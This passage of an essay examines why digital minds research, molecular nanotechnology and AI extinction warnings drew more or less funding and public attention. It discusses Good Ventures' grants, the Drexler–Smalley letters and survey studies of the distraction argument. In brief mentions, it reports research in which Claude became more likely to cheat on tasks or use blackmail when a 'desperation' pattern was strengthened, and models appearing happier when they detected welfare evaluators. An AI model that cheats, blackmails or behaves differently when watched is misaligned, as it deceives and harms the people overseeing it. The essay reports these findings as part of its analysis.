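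His critics inferred other reasons. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure could no longer get grants from Open Philanthropy, suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism and that Moskovitz and Tuna did not think the work valuable. Moskovitz replied that he generally did think it valuable. Habryka also guessed that they wanted to avoid subjects that could hurt their reputation or seemed weird. He would have been very surprised if work on digital minds had hurt their reputation, and he argued that people who plan to control AI systems ought to ask whether those systems matter morally. Another reader remarked that nearly all the recent bad press had been about work that Good Ventures would keep funding.

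On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced in the same discussion that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds. It gave no reason and said the change was not huge, partly because it was by then working with more donors.

The episode is unusually useful because one pair of donors chose between two futures for AI at the same time. They kept funding work on the future in which AI threatens people and declined to fund work on the one in which AI may be harmed. This is consistent with the threat hypothesis, but Moskovitz's own account fits better, because they also kept their full budget for farm animals, which pose no threat. He said that he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being convinced, and that he would rather leave it to someone who felt strongly about it. He gave up the causes where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble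 was high. Fear of AI may have contributed indirectly, by taking up the time he would have needed for anything else.

### How far belief exceeds support

The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed thought digital minds were much more likely than one would expect from the size of the field. The median expert gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 40% chance that someone will create one by 2040, and a 65% chance by 2100. Only 12% put the chance of creation below 50%. Asked to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040, the experts expected digital minds' total capacity for welfare to equal that of a billion humans within five years of that arrival.

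Even if the sample's bias made the forecasts ten times too high, the chance of a digital mind by 2030 would be 2% instead of 20%. That is still a lot for something that could soon involve the equivalent of a billion people. Berger's colleagues took up AI risk on similar reasoning, so doubts about likelihood can't by themselves explain why digital minds received so much less.

The experts disagreed about whether digital minds would have good or bad lives overall, but leaned slightly towards good, since developers might design them to be content. A donor who looks for the worst outcomes might reasonably give this scenario lower priority.

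Public opinion is harder to interpret. Longterm Wiki reports that 70% of people favoured a ban on sentient AI in 2023 and that 40% support rights for AI, but it doesn't name the surveys. Someone could want a ban because sentient machines sound dangerous or because it seems wrong to create something that might suffer. The Sentience Institute has found that people give more moral consideration to an AI they perceive as sentient than to one they perceive as autonomous. Autonomy is the more threatening of the two qualities, so threat does not seem to produce this moral concern.

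Governments have done little in response to either feeling. Caviola and colleagues cite a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which AI welfare has the least governance coverage of 24 kinds of AI risk. The EU's code of practice for its AI Act does list risks to non-human welfare among the risks developers should consider. In the United States, legislators in Ohio, South Carolina and Washington have introduced bills to ban legal personhood for AI. The experts in Caviola and Saad's study expected such reluctance to last. They thought basic protection from harm might win moderate public support within ten years of the first digital mind, but full civil rights would not.

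### Why the field stayed small

The lack of an agreed test for experience is a serious practical obstacle. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that no available test can settle whether an AI is conscious. Asking the system doesn't help much, because developers can train it to give a particular answer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to measurements of Anthropic's newer models in which they appeared markedly happier once they detected that the welfare team was asking. Donors who fund work on model welfare therefore can't tell whether a model has any experience to improve, while those who fund safety research can at least count how often a model misbehaves.

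Some people conclude that the work should wait. One participant in the Good Ventures discussion expected little AI suffering before human-level AI arrives, and thought that such AI would help people answer the question before they made any permanent commitments. Another replied that people could have said the same about farm animals, and that factory farming is hard to undo now that so many people eat its products. A third pointed out that vast numbers of digital minds might already exist by the time anyone studied the question. He also thought the research could be useful sooner, because humans might want to offer a misaligned AI a deal and would need to know what it wants.

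This dispute about tractability probably explains part of the field's small size. It explains the recent growth less well, since there was still no reliable test in 2026. But *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, Longview, 2026) reports a lot of progress on a narrower question, whether language models can accurately describe their own internal states. The question of what it would mean for a model to experience something as good or bad remains much more neglected.

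The subject has also been held back because its moral claims are unfamiliar. A participant in the Good Ventures discussion said that even highly educated friends found it strange to spend money on the welfare of future machines, and imagined a hostile article about spending millions on robot minds that don't exist yet. Wild animals and insects, also on the unofficial list of losers, are similarly unfamiliar causes. Unfamiliarity explains better than perceived threat does why chickens kept their funding. But it can't fully explain Moskovitz's refusal, since he already accepted that digital minds could matter.

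Studying digital minds seems to have become less damaging to a researcher's reputation. In 2022 Google dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had said publicly that its chatbot was sentient. Three years later Google researchers organised a conference on AI consciousness. The field grew over the same period, as one would expect if fear of ridicule had kept people out. However, a field's growth also makes its subject more respectable.

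A conflict with developers' interests ought to be a strong barrier, because the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expect companies to create most of the first digital minds. Some noted that protecting an AI's welfare could limit a company's ability to monitor it or shut it down. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues that companies should avoid building systems that even seem conscious, and says there is "zero evidence" that today's systems are conscious. Yet Anthropic, which also sells AI systems, has done more for their possible welfare than any of its competitors.

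Anthropic has probably given up little so far by taking these measures, and some of the research is useful to it anyway. Its researchers identified 171 patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to cheat on tasks or use blackmail. Strengthening the one for calm had the opposite effect. The researchers did not claim that Claude feels anything, but suggested that treating it as though it does might make it safer. The conflict between model welfare and Anthropic's commercial interests would become much sharper if a welfare assessment ever counted against a profitable product or training method.

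### Growth before the alarms of 2026

Attention to digital minds rose in 2025, before Mythos Preview appeared or OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The joint funding call came in May, Good Ventures changed its mind in October, and the press covered AI consciousness more often. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* attributed the call to growing interest in a "seriously overlooked" subject, Anthropic's attention to it, and scientists' increasing willingness to take AI sentience seriously, none of which is a new danger to humans.

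A year later, zdgroff listed similar changes, including better research on models' self-reports and AI agents that now act more independently and interact with one another. The second change clearly matters for safety, but zdgroff wanted to know what these interactions mean for the AI systems' interests, if they have any.

Public arguments in 2026 were also about whether machines can feel. The biologist Richard Dawkins spent three days talking to Claude and declared it conscious, and critics accused him of confusing clever behaviour with inner experience. Pope Leo XIV wrote in an encyclical on AI that such systems do not feel joy or pain. This question drew attention because chatbots had come to seem so human, a result of companies improving a product that people want to talk to.

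All this counts against the threat hypothesis, but the evidence is weaker because much of the press coverage in 2025 was about harm to people. Caviola and colleagues describe many reports of "AI psychosis", in which chatbot users develop delusions. They say that much of the debate concerned the risks of emotionally compelling machines and assumed that the machines were probably not conscious. Such articles add to the discussion of AI consciousness without showing more concern for AI systems.

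Funding for digital minds research is also hard to separate from fear of AI. Longview, Macroscopic and Good Ventures all fund AI safety, and Longview's ideal applicant understands how digital minds relate to catastrophic risk. In its call for proposals, Longview also warns against "overzealous sympathy" that could block measures to reduce such risks. Donors who became interested in AI because it frightened them may then have asked whether it can suffer. If so, fear would have helped build the field indirectly, although nobody in the field was warning of a new threat to humans.

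The 2025 growth is therefore better evidence about what makes a small field expand than about how attention is divided. Discussion of AI increased in general, and nobody has measured whether digital minds gained a larger share of it. Caviola and colleagues, who report the 2025 growth, are also prominent members of the field. At the machine-learning conferences, the share of papers on digital minds was still close to zero.

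## Molecular nanotechnology: a threat that drove scientists away

Digital minds received little support while the main danger was to the minds themselves. Molecular nanotechnology also received little, even though people feared that machines built atom by atom could destroy all life on Earth. A leading American champion of nanotechnology publicly argued that such machines were impossible and that talk of them was frightening people. He may have been right about the chemistry, but he also had a research programme to protect, which makes this the clearest case of a threat driving support away.

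### Assemblers and grey goo

Ordinary manufacturing handles atoms in bulk, by cutting, melting or mixing materials that contain trillions of them. In living cells, ribosomes work more precisely, reading instructions from a strand of RNA and joining small molecules in the specified order to make proteins. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler took this as proof that molecule-sized machines can follow a program and build complicated things. He expected engineers to design proteins that act as motors and bearings, and to use them to build tiny robot arms. He thought engineers would eventually make "assemblers", which could build almost anything from common materials. He later named this goal molecular manufacturing.

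An assembler that can build almost anything can also build another assembler. A few machines could therefore quickly become billions, which would make production very cheap but also dangerous. Artificial "bacteria" tougher than real ones could spread on the wind and, in Drexler's words, "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". They could do this without any hostile intent. People who followed the subject called this the grey goo problem.

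Drexler thought that engineers could prevent such an accident fairly easily. They could keep the machines in sealed laboratories, limit the number of times each one could copy itself, or make it depend on a chemical not found in nature. Theft and deliberate abuse worried him more. A state with assemblers could produce new weapons in days, and if it also had advanced AI, it would no longer need its citizens to work and might get rid of them. Defences would be much harder to design than dangerous replicators, just as an immune system is more complicated than a bacterium. He therefore wanted democracies to develop the technology first and saw the danger as a reason to do more research.

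The same chapter warns that AI systems could out-think whole societies and displace humanity. Both warnings concerned extinction, so severity can't explain why funding for AI safety eventually multiplied after later warnings while molecular manufacturing never acquired a field of comparable size.

### From inspiration to alarm

The book at first attracted Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who later won a Nobel Prize. He read it in 1991 and called it the "trigger event" for his work in nanotechnology. He then spent about a decade campaigning for a national research effort. The US government announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and gave it about $464 million in its first budget year, for work on materials, electronics and other subjects far less exotic than assemblers.

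That April, Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could destroy humanity because their products might copy themselves (*Why the future doesn't need us*, 2000). Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He thought assemblers were quite likely within 20 years. Drexler had responded to the danger by asking for more research funding and proposing a defence, a kind of immune system for the planet. Joy rejected this defence because it might itself attack living things. The only realistic choice he saw was "relinquishment", in which scientists would give up research that was too dangerous, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

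Joy's history shows how much perceived threat depends on likelihood. Reading *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s made him feel calm about the future. He raised ethical concerns at a conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon, and he went back to software. In 1999 a colleague told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical. He reread the book and was dismayed by how little he remembered of its long section on dangers. The warnings were the same, but he now believed someone might build the machines.

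Others soon spread the alarm. Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about nanotechnology gone wrong, in 2002. In Britain, remarks by the Prince of Wales in 2003 led to "banner headlines" about grey goo, according to Physics World, the magazine of the Institute of Physics. Scientists seeking government funding to develop better materials now had to answer questions about whether nanotechnology could end the world.

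### Smalley against Drexler

The dispute culminated in four letters between Drexler and Smalley, printed in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. In the introduction to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) writes that Smalley's objections went beyond science, because he believed that speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. In his first letter, Drexler quotes Smalley as saying, "We should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology", and adding that the national initiative should go forward.

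Smalley's original scientific objection was that a machine placing one atom precisely must also control the atoms around it, which would take several tiny fingers. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules in position and let ordinary chemical forces join them, and he pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers.

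Smalley responded to the mention of enzymes by arguing that they need water, and that chemistry done in water can't produce steel, silicon or most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler meant something that worked like an enzyme but without water, Smalley argued, he would have to explain a kind of chemistry that nobody knew.

Drexler replied that his factories would use computer-controlled conveyors and positioning arms to bring molecules together, not enzymes or roaming robots. Holding the molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions, and for well-chosen molecules each step could happen millions of times a second with very few errors. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond. Making a machine's moving parts a million times smaller would also let them move a million times as often, so a small factory could produce a lot for its weight.

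In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction. The atoms have to pass through a complicated series of arrangements, and a robot arm that moves in only a few directions can't guide them. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He then accused Drexler and his followers of scaring children. Before a talk to about 700 pupils near Houston, he had read the 30 best of several hundred essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of those writers were deeply worried.

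Smalley's argument about fingers missed what Drexler had proposed, but his demand for a list of workable reactions was fair. Drexler could offer only theory and computer models, mainly from his own 1992 book, because nobody had built even a simple assembler. Smalley went too far in treating this as a silent admission that the idea could not work. The following June, in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who agreed with Smalley's conclusion, but none who would defend the claim that controlled chemistry requires water. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute, and the scientists may have had better reasons for agreeing with Smalley's conclusion.

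### The programme and the missing review

Two days after the letters appeared, President George W. Bush signed an act that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years, so public alarm had evidently not stopped Congress from supporting the field. Smalley's supporters could say that Congress supported it because he and others had calmed the public, but no evidence settles whether the money was ever at risk.

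Drexler's vision may have helped to raise the money. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that politicians who discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential were thinking of molecular manufacturing, not "stain-free nano-pants". If so, the programme benefited from the promise of assemblers while its scientists denied that anyone could build them. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) describes American policy as excluding molecular assembly altogether. Both publications took Drexler's side, so they are better evidence of how his supporters saw the policy than of why officials adopted it.

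Throughout the exchange, Drexler asked for an independent scientific review of his proposals, which would have cost very little. The act instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", chemists' term for molecules that join up without a machine to place them. In 2006, a National Research Council committee found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate molecular manufacturing systems would be, and it favoured funding experiments that might connect the theory to real devices. The committee was more open-minded than Smalley, but no large federal programme for molecular manufacturing followed.

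By then Drexler was also taking the unusual step of playing down grey goo, the most famous danger in his own book, because it had made the rest harder to discuss. In June 2004, he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which argues that a factory does not need self-copying machines to make things at the molecular scale. Machines that cannot copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and diverted attention from serious matters, such as competition between countries.

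British scientists were turning to the possible health risks of nanotubes and other very small particles. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (November 2003) reported on a workshop where some experts wanted more research on these risks, and many participants thought self-replicating robots were probably physically impossible. The Society's full report, published with the Royal Academy of Engineering in July 2004, found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. Researchers could test the particles for safety because companies were already making them, but they had no assembler to test.

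### Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) later turned the preference for present problems into a general argument. He describes a habit of beginning with a remote possibility and ending with a duty to act now. One of his examples is the claim that if molecular manufacturing were achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise our economies. The claim starts from an uncertain condition but then treats the future as settled. Nordmann objects only when the "if" disappears in this way and anyone who doubts the technology seems irresponsible.

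He also distinguishes what the laws of nature permit from what people can build. Drexler's case has a gap here because it relied heavily on established physical principles, and a machine can obey the laws of physics yet be impossible for any engineer to build. Public debate can hide this gap, because people take ethicists' arguments about a technology as a sign that it is coming.

Nordmann's practical objection is that ethical concern is "a scarce resource" that people should not waste on incredible futures. He wants ethicists to examine present choices, such as which promises scientists make and how governments divide research money, or to wait for specific problems to appear, as he said nanoparticle toxicity had.

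Drexler had made almost the same point about scarcity two decades earlier. "People concerned about technology and the future are a limited resource", he wrote in *Engines of Creation*, and he feared that they would waste their efforts on trying to stop technology. He and Nordmann agreed that concern is limited but disagreed about which problems were real. Nordmann's argument also assumes that people would otherwise work on the problems he considers real. A philosopher who gives up writing about assemblers will not necessarily start work on toxic particles, where knowing chemistry is more useful.

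Grunwald, a philosopher of technology, thinks speculation has a place in reflection on future technologies as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge supports it. He calls the result explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics, because it can't guide decisions about a particular technology. He includes in it the study of what visions of the future mean. He thus concedes much of Nordmann's complaint but rejects the conclusion that the work is a waste.

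A bolder defence uses ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Preparing for a bad enough outcome can be worthwhile even when it is very unlikely, and few outcomes are worse than the loss of the biosphere. But nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability of grey goo, and when a catastrophe is large enough, almost any guess above zero justifies some spending. A cheap review of the kind Drexler requested would have been a sensible response, because it might have improved the guess.

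### Fear of blame or doubts about chemistry

The simplest explanation for the lack of support is that scientists thought the proposal would not work. Their doubts came before the public alarm. Physicists told Joy around 1990 that nanotechnology might fail, a decade before his essay and before there was a national initiative to protect. Because most chemists considered the idea hopeless, funding agencies had reason to reject it even if they did not fear bad publicity.

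Smalley's disbelief explains his public campaign less well. Scientists usually ignore proposals they think impossible, but Smalley attacked this one in a popular magazine, at a press conference and in front of schoolchildren, and he repeatedly tied his objections to public fear. He probably believed his chemical objections. But a scientist who expects the public to blame his field for a danger has an extra reason to call that danger impossible, and little reason to support a study that might show it is possible.

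The evidence for this second motive comes mostly from one chemist, and partly from quotations chosen by his opponent. Nobody in the dispute counted how many researchers avoided the subject or asked them why. So it is reasonable to conclude that alarm made an unpopular proposal harder to study, but not that molecular manufacturing would have flourished without the alarm.

Whether a threat attracts or repels support seems to depend partly on who controls the money. Drexler needed help from the scientists and officials who ran nanotechnology, and they stood to lose a large budget if the public associated their work with grey goo. AI safety got its early money from private donors who did not depend on AI's reputation, so they could pay people to study its dangers even if that embarrassed the researchers building it.

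## Extinction warnings and present harms: competition for public attention

Richard Smalley feared that talk of catastrophe would reduce public support for nanotechnology. In 2023, by contrast, the heads of the leading AI companies themselves signed a warning about extinction. Many of its critics were people who study the harm AI already does. They said such warnings drew attention away from discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers, and flattered the companies by making their products sound immensely powerful. If they were right about attention, the threat hypothesis would have a mechanism, because alarm about one future would directly take attention from less alarming problems.

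### The distraction argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing large language models. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied with a statement asking for a focus on concrete, short-term risks (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, *Setting the AI Agenda*, 2024). The one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May, and in June the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". They wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

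Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that treating hypothetical harms as more important than existing ones shifts money and legislators' attention. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that talk of extinction also serves technology companies, because a product that might end the world sounds like a good investment, and because a company may prefer rules for machines that don't exist yet to rules for what it sells now. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised the same worry in 2016, before ChatGPT, when they wrote about a "blind spot" in AI research.

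For each supposed effect of extinction talk, such as more hype and investment, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether the effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it keeps anyone from dealing with present harms. Investment did rise, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors and also made people more worried about extinction. According to the paper, technology executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could well be a distraction, but their prominence probably doesn't come from the extinction debate.

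The point about company interests can be used against both sides. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that speculative predictions should not crowd out more immediate problems. Meta gives away some of its AI models, and rules written to prevent a catastrophe might have restricted that. So an executive's agreement with either camp is poor evidence that the camp is right.

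People on the other side mostly reply that the two concerns are compatible. The policy researcher Séb Krier compared the quarrel to geothermal engineers being angry at scientists who work on carbon capture. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that we should generally presume claims of distraction to be false, because people concerned about one danger from AI tend to be concerned about others. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, misinformation might keep a government from containing a pandemic, so on this view work on misinformation also helps address the risk of extinction.

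Critics who think the extinction warnings are false can object to them even if the warnings take no attention away from present harms, because attention to a negligible risk is wasted. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) responds to this objection in the *Nature* editorial, arguing that the more disastrous a failure would be, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. So the two camps disagree mainly about how likely extinction is, and evidence about which concerns get media coverage won't settle that.

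*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the fear of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms describes what AI may do in the global South. It mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before large language models arrived.

### Limited space for public problems

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" that might explain why problems compete in this way. At first, specialists may be alarmed by a problem, but the public hardly notices it. Then the public suddenly discovers it and is eager for a solution. Enthusiasm fades as people realise how much a solution would cost, and interest gradually declines. In the last, long stage, the problem gets occasional attention but remains largely unsolved. New institutions set up while interest is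 high often outlast it. Later research found that the American government created and reorganised agencies most actively during or just after a peak of public concern.

Public attention to AI extinction risk fits the early part of this cycle well. Specialists had discussed the risk for two decades before the public discovered it in the spring of 2023, and Google searches for it had fallen back by the end of that year. The British taskforce created that spring still exists, now as the AI Security Institute.

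Downs explains why attention leaves a problem but says less about where it goes. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The rise and fall of social problems*, treat public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas each have a limited "carrying capacity", such as a newspaper's pages or a committee's hours. People who promote a problem have to compete for this space and supply fresh drama to keep it. Geels and Penna, quoted in *Celebrity status*, describe the resulting hierarchy, in which a few problems become celebrities, a larger number survive because professionals and activists keep working on them, and most stay on the margins.

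Misaligned superintelligence almost became one of the most prominent public issues in 2023. Algorithmic discrimination probably gets a moderate amount of attention and has its own researchers and campaigners. Brain emulation gets little. It has no obvious source of dramatic weekly news, which would put it at a disadvantage even if people thought it just as likely as superintelligence.

Besides competition, Hilgartner and Bosk describe links between arenas that help problems grow. A hearing about extinction may lead a journalist to write about AI, and the journalist may then interview someone who studies discrimination. The extra news space for AI could come from coverage of sport or tax policy. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether the warnings hurt other AI subjects, which is an empirical question.

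### Whether worry is limited too

A related idea about people's emotions, the "finite pool of worry", holds that someone who becomes more worried about one threat will worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. She and Lorraine Whitmarsh later found that the 2008 recession had displaced some concern about climate change.

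COVID-19 was a much harder test. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by only a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, more than half of the sample still thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world than the virus.

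People talked much less about climate change during the pandemic. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first months. In the United States, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined every link that people shared on Facebook and found that sharing about climate change fell by 80% as the virus spread. It recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured both attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change but did not worry about it less. The study therefore found limited support for the finite pool of worry, an idea that Weber, one of the co-authors, had helped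 to establish.

Worry about war does not seem to displace worry about climate either. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly concerned about climate-related weather, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. This is weaker evidence than the British panel, because nobody had surveyed these people before the war, and anxious people may report high concern about everything. The paper's review of earlier work also includes some evidence that worry is limited, such as a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic.

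The distraction argument therefore looks more plausible as a claim about what people discuss than about what they care about. Even for discussion, the comparison with the pandemic favors the critics, because the pandemic closed schools and killed people's relatives, while the extinction warnings were a few weeks of news about something that might happen.

Attention can also create worry. CU Boulder (2020) reported experiments in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even briefly, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. Some of the current fear of superintelligence could therefore have come from the coverage.

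### An experiment with headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument directly. They ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ between groups.

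The February participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and severity, so in May they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines on participants' average rating.

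| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
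| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *P* value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. By the usual standard of 0.05, the headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing existential harm. They did not reliably change people's views of immediate harm. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are positive, and the February rise in AI's perceived capability to cause it was statistically significant, but the June experiment did not confirm that rise.

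The only negative estimate is the best evidence that extinction warnings distract from present harms. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level. The drop did not appear in June, but the June sample was entirely American, while half of the May sample was British. The June result therefore doesn't rule out an effect in Britain.

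Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. More surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally. The similar impact ratings fit Jonathan Wiener's argument that people don't respond to enormous losses in proportion to their size, but they fit poorly with the threat hypothesis, which requires severity to matter.

### What a survey can't show about institutions

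Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals thought after reading five headlines. They did not measure the effect of months of coverage, or how newspapers, donors and legislatures divide limited space, money and time. Survey respondents can give every risk the highest rating, but an institution that gives more to one risk has less left for the others. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", which is reasonable advice, but the experiments can't show whether institutions follow it.

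*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar judgement, citing Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. It also suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative minds and agents easier to imagine, though nobody has yet established how much this contributes.

Some evidence about institutions comes from an analysis posted on a forum in late 2023. Its author works in AI governance and discloses being closer to the extinction camp. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Britain's AI Safety Summit in November was stronger evidence for the critics' view, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organisers said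 that existing international and national processes were better suited to addressing present harms. A House of Lords report took the critics' view that apocalyptic fears should not distract policymakers.

Grants for work on present harms continued after the extinction warnings. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for similar work. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were also higher after the warnings than before. In a statistical model, interest in extinction had no clear effect on most related searches, although more interest in extinction was associated with less interest in copyright.

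None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. ChatGPT increased interest in nearly every AI topic, so present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they otherwise would have. The same doubt applies to research, where papers on racial harm increased but safety papers increased much faster. The evidence does count against the stronger claim that extinction warnings pushed present harms off the agenda.

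### Opinion articles in Sweden

Bruinsma and colleagues studied what influential people in Sweden chose to write about AI. They searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, but only 74 that were really about it. Three researchers divided the 74 among themselves and recorded whether each article's main argument concerned a concrete risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk.

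| Authors | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Academic | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academic together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Political | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| **Total** | **11** | **31** | **32** |

In the articles Bruinsma and colleagues studied, those about short-term risk outnumbered those about long-term risk by almost three to one. Both kinds became more common after ChatGPT appeared, but articles about short-term risk increased more, so extinction warnings did not crowd out present harms in these articles. The numbers for four of the five author types don't add up to their published totals, but the differences are only one or two articles.

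Coverage of long-term risk also depended on very few people. One mathematician wrote four of the eleven articles, and no computer scientist wrote any. This is what Hilgartner and Bosk would expect of a problem that a small group keeps in public view. Politicians never wrote about long-term risk and usually didn't mention risk at all, so academics seem to have led the debate.

The study is small, and a single reader judged how to classify each article. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had said in the title of a co-written article that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. She disclosed this, and other team members classified her articles. Opinion pages may also differ from news reports. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines, where alarmist coverage often drew on existential themes.

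Larger studies of news coverage suggest that events drive much of it. Xian and colleagues found that coverage of generative AI rose sharply around technical breakthroughs and policy debates. A new product can therefore draw attention to AI before anyone warns about it. Nguyen, as described by Bruinsma and colleagues, found that 47% of articles focused on AI explicitly discussed risks such as cybercrime, surveillance and biased data.

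### Which headlines people click

Newspapers might still favour frightening futures if readers prefer them. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) studied experiments by Upworthy, a website that showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Their main analysis covered 12,448 experiments and 53,699 headlines. Because the story stayed the same, differences in clicks came from the presentation, not the event.

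In a headline of average length, each negative word increased the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word reduced it by 1.0%, both in relative terms. At the average click rate of 1.39%, one negative word would add about three clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared. This effect is tiny for one reader but could matter to an editor who chooses headlines all day.

Robertson and colleagues predicted that words expressing fear would attract clicks, but a typical increase in such words reduced the odds of a click by 0.7%. Sadness increased the odds by the same amount, and anger had no clear effect. These results give little support to the common assumption that frightening stories win readers, although negative stories do have an advantage. Technology was not among the topics the researchers identified, and people may react differently to a headline about AI.

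Campaigners have found it hard to keep people interested in extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health than when they dealt with extinction. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. They work for campaign and policy organisations that want the public to act on AI risk, so they had no obvious reason to play down a message that worked.

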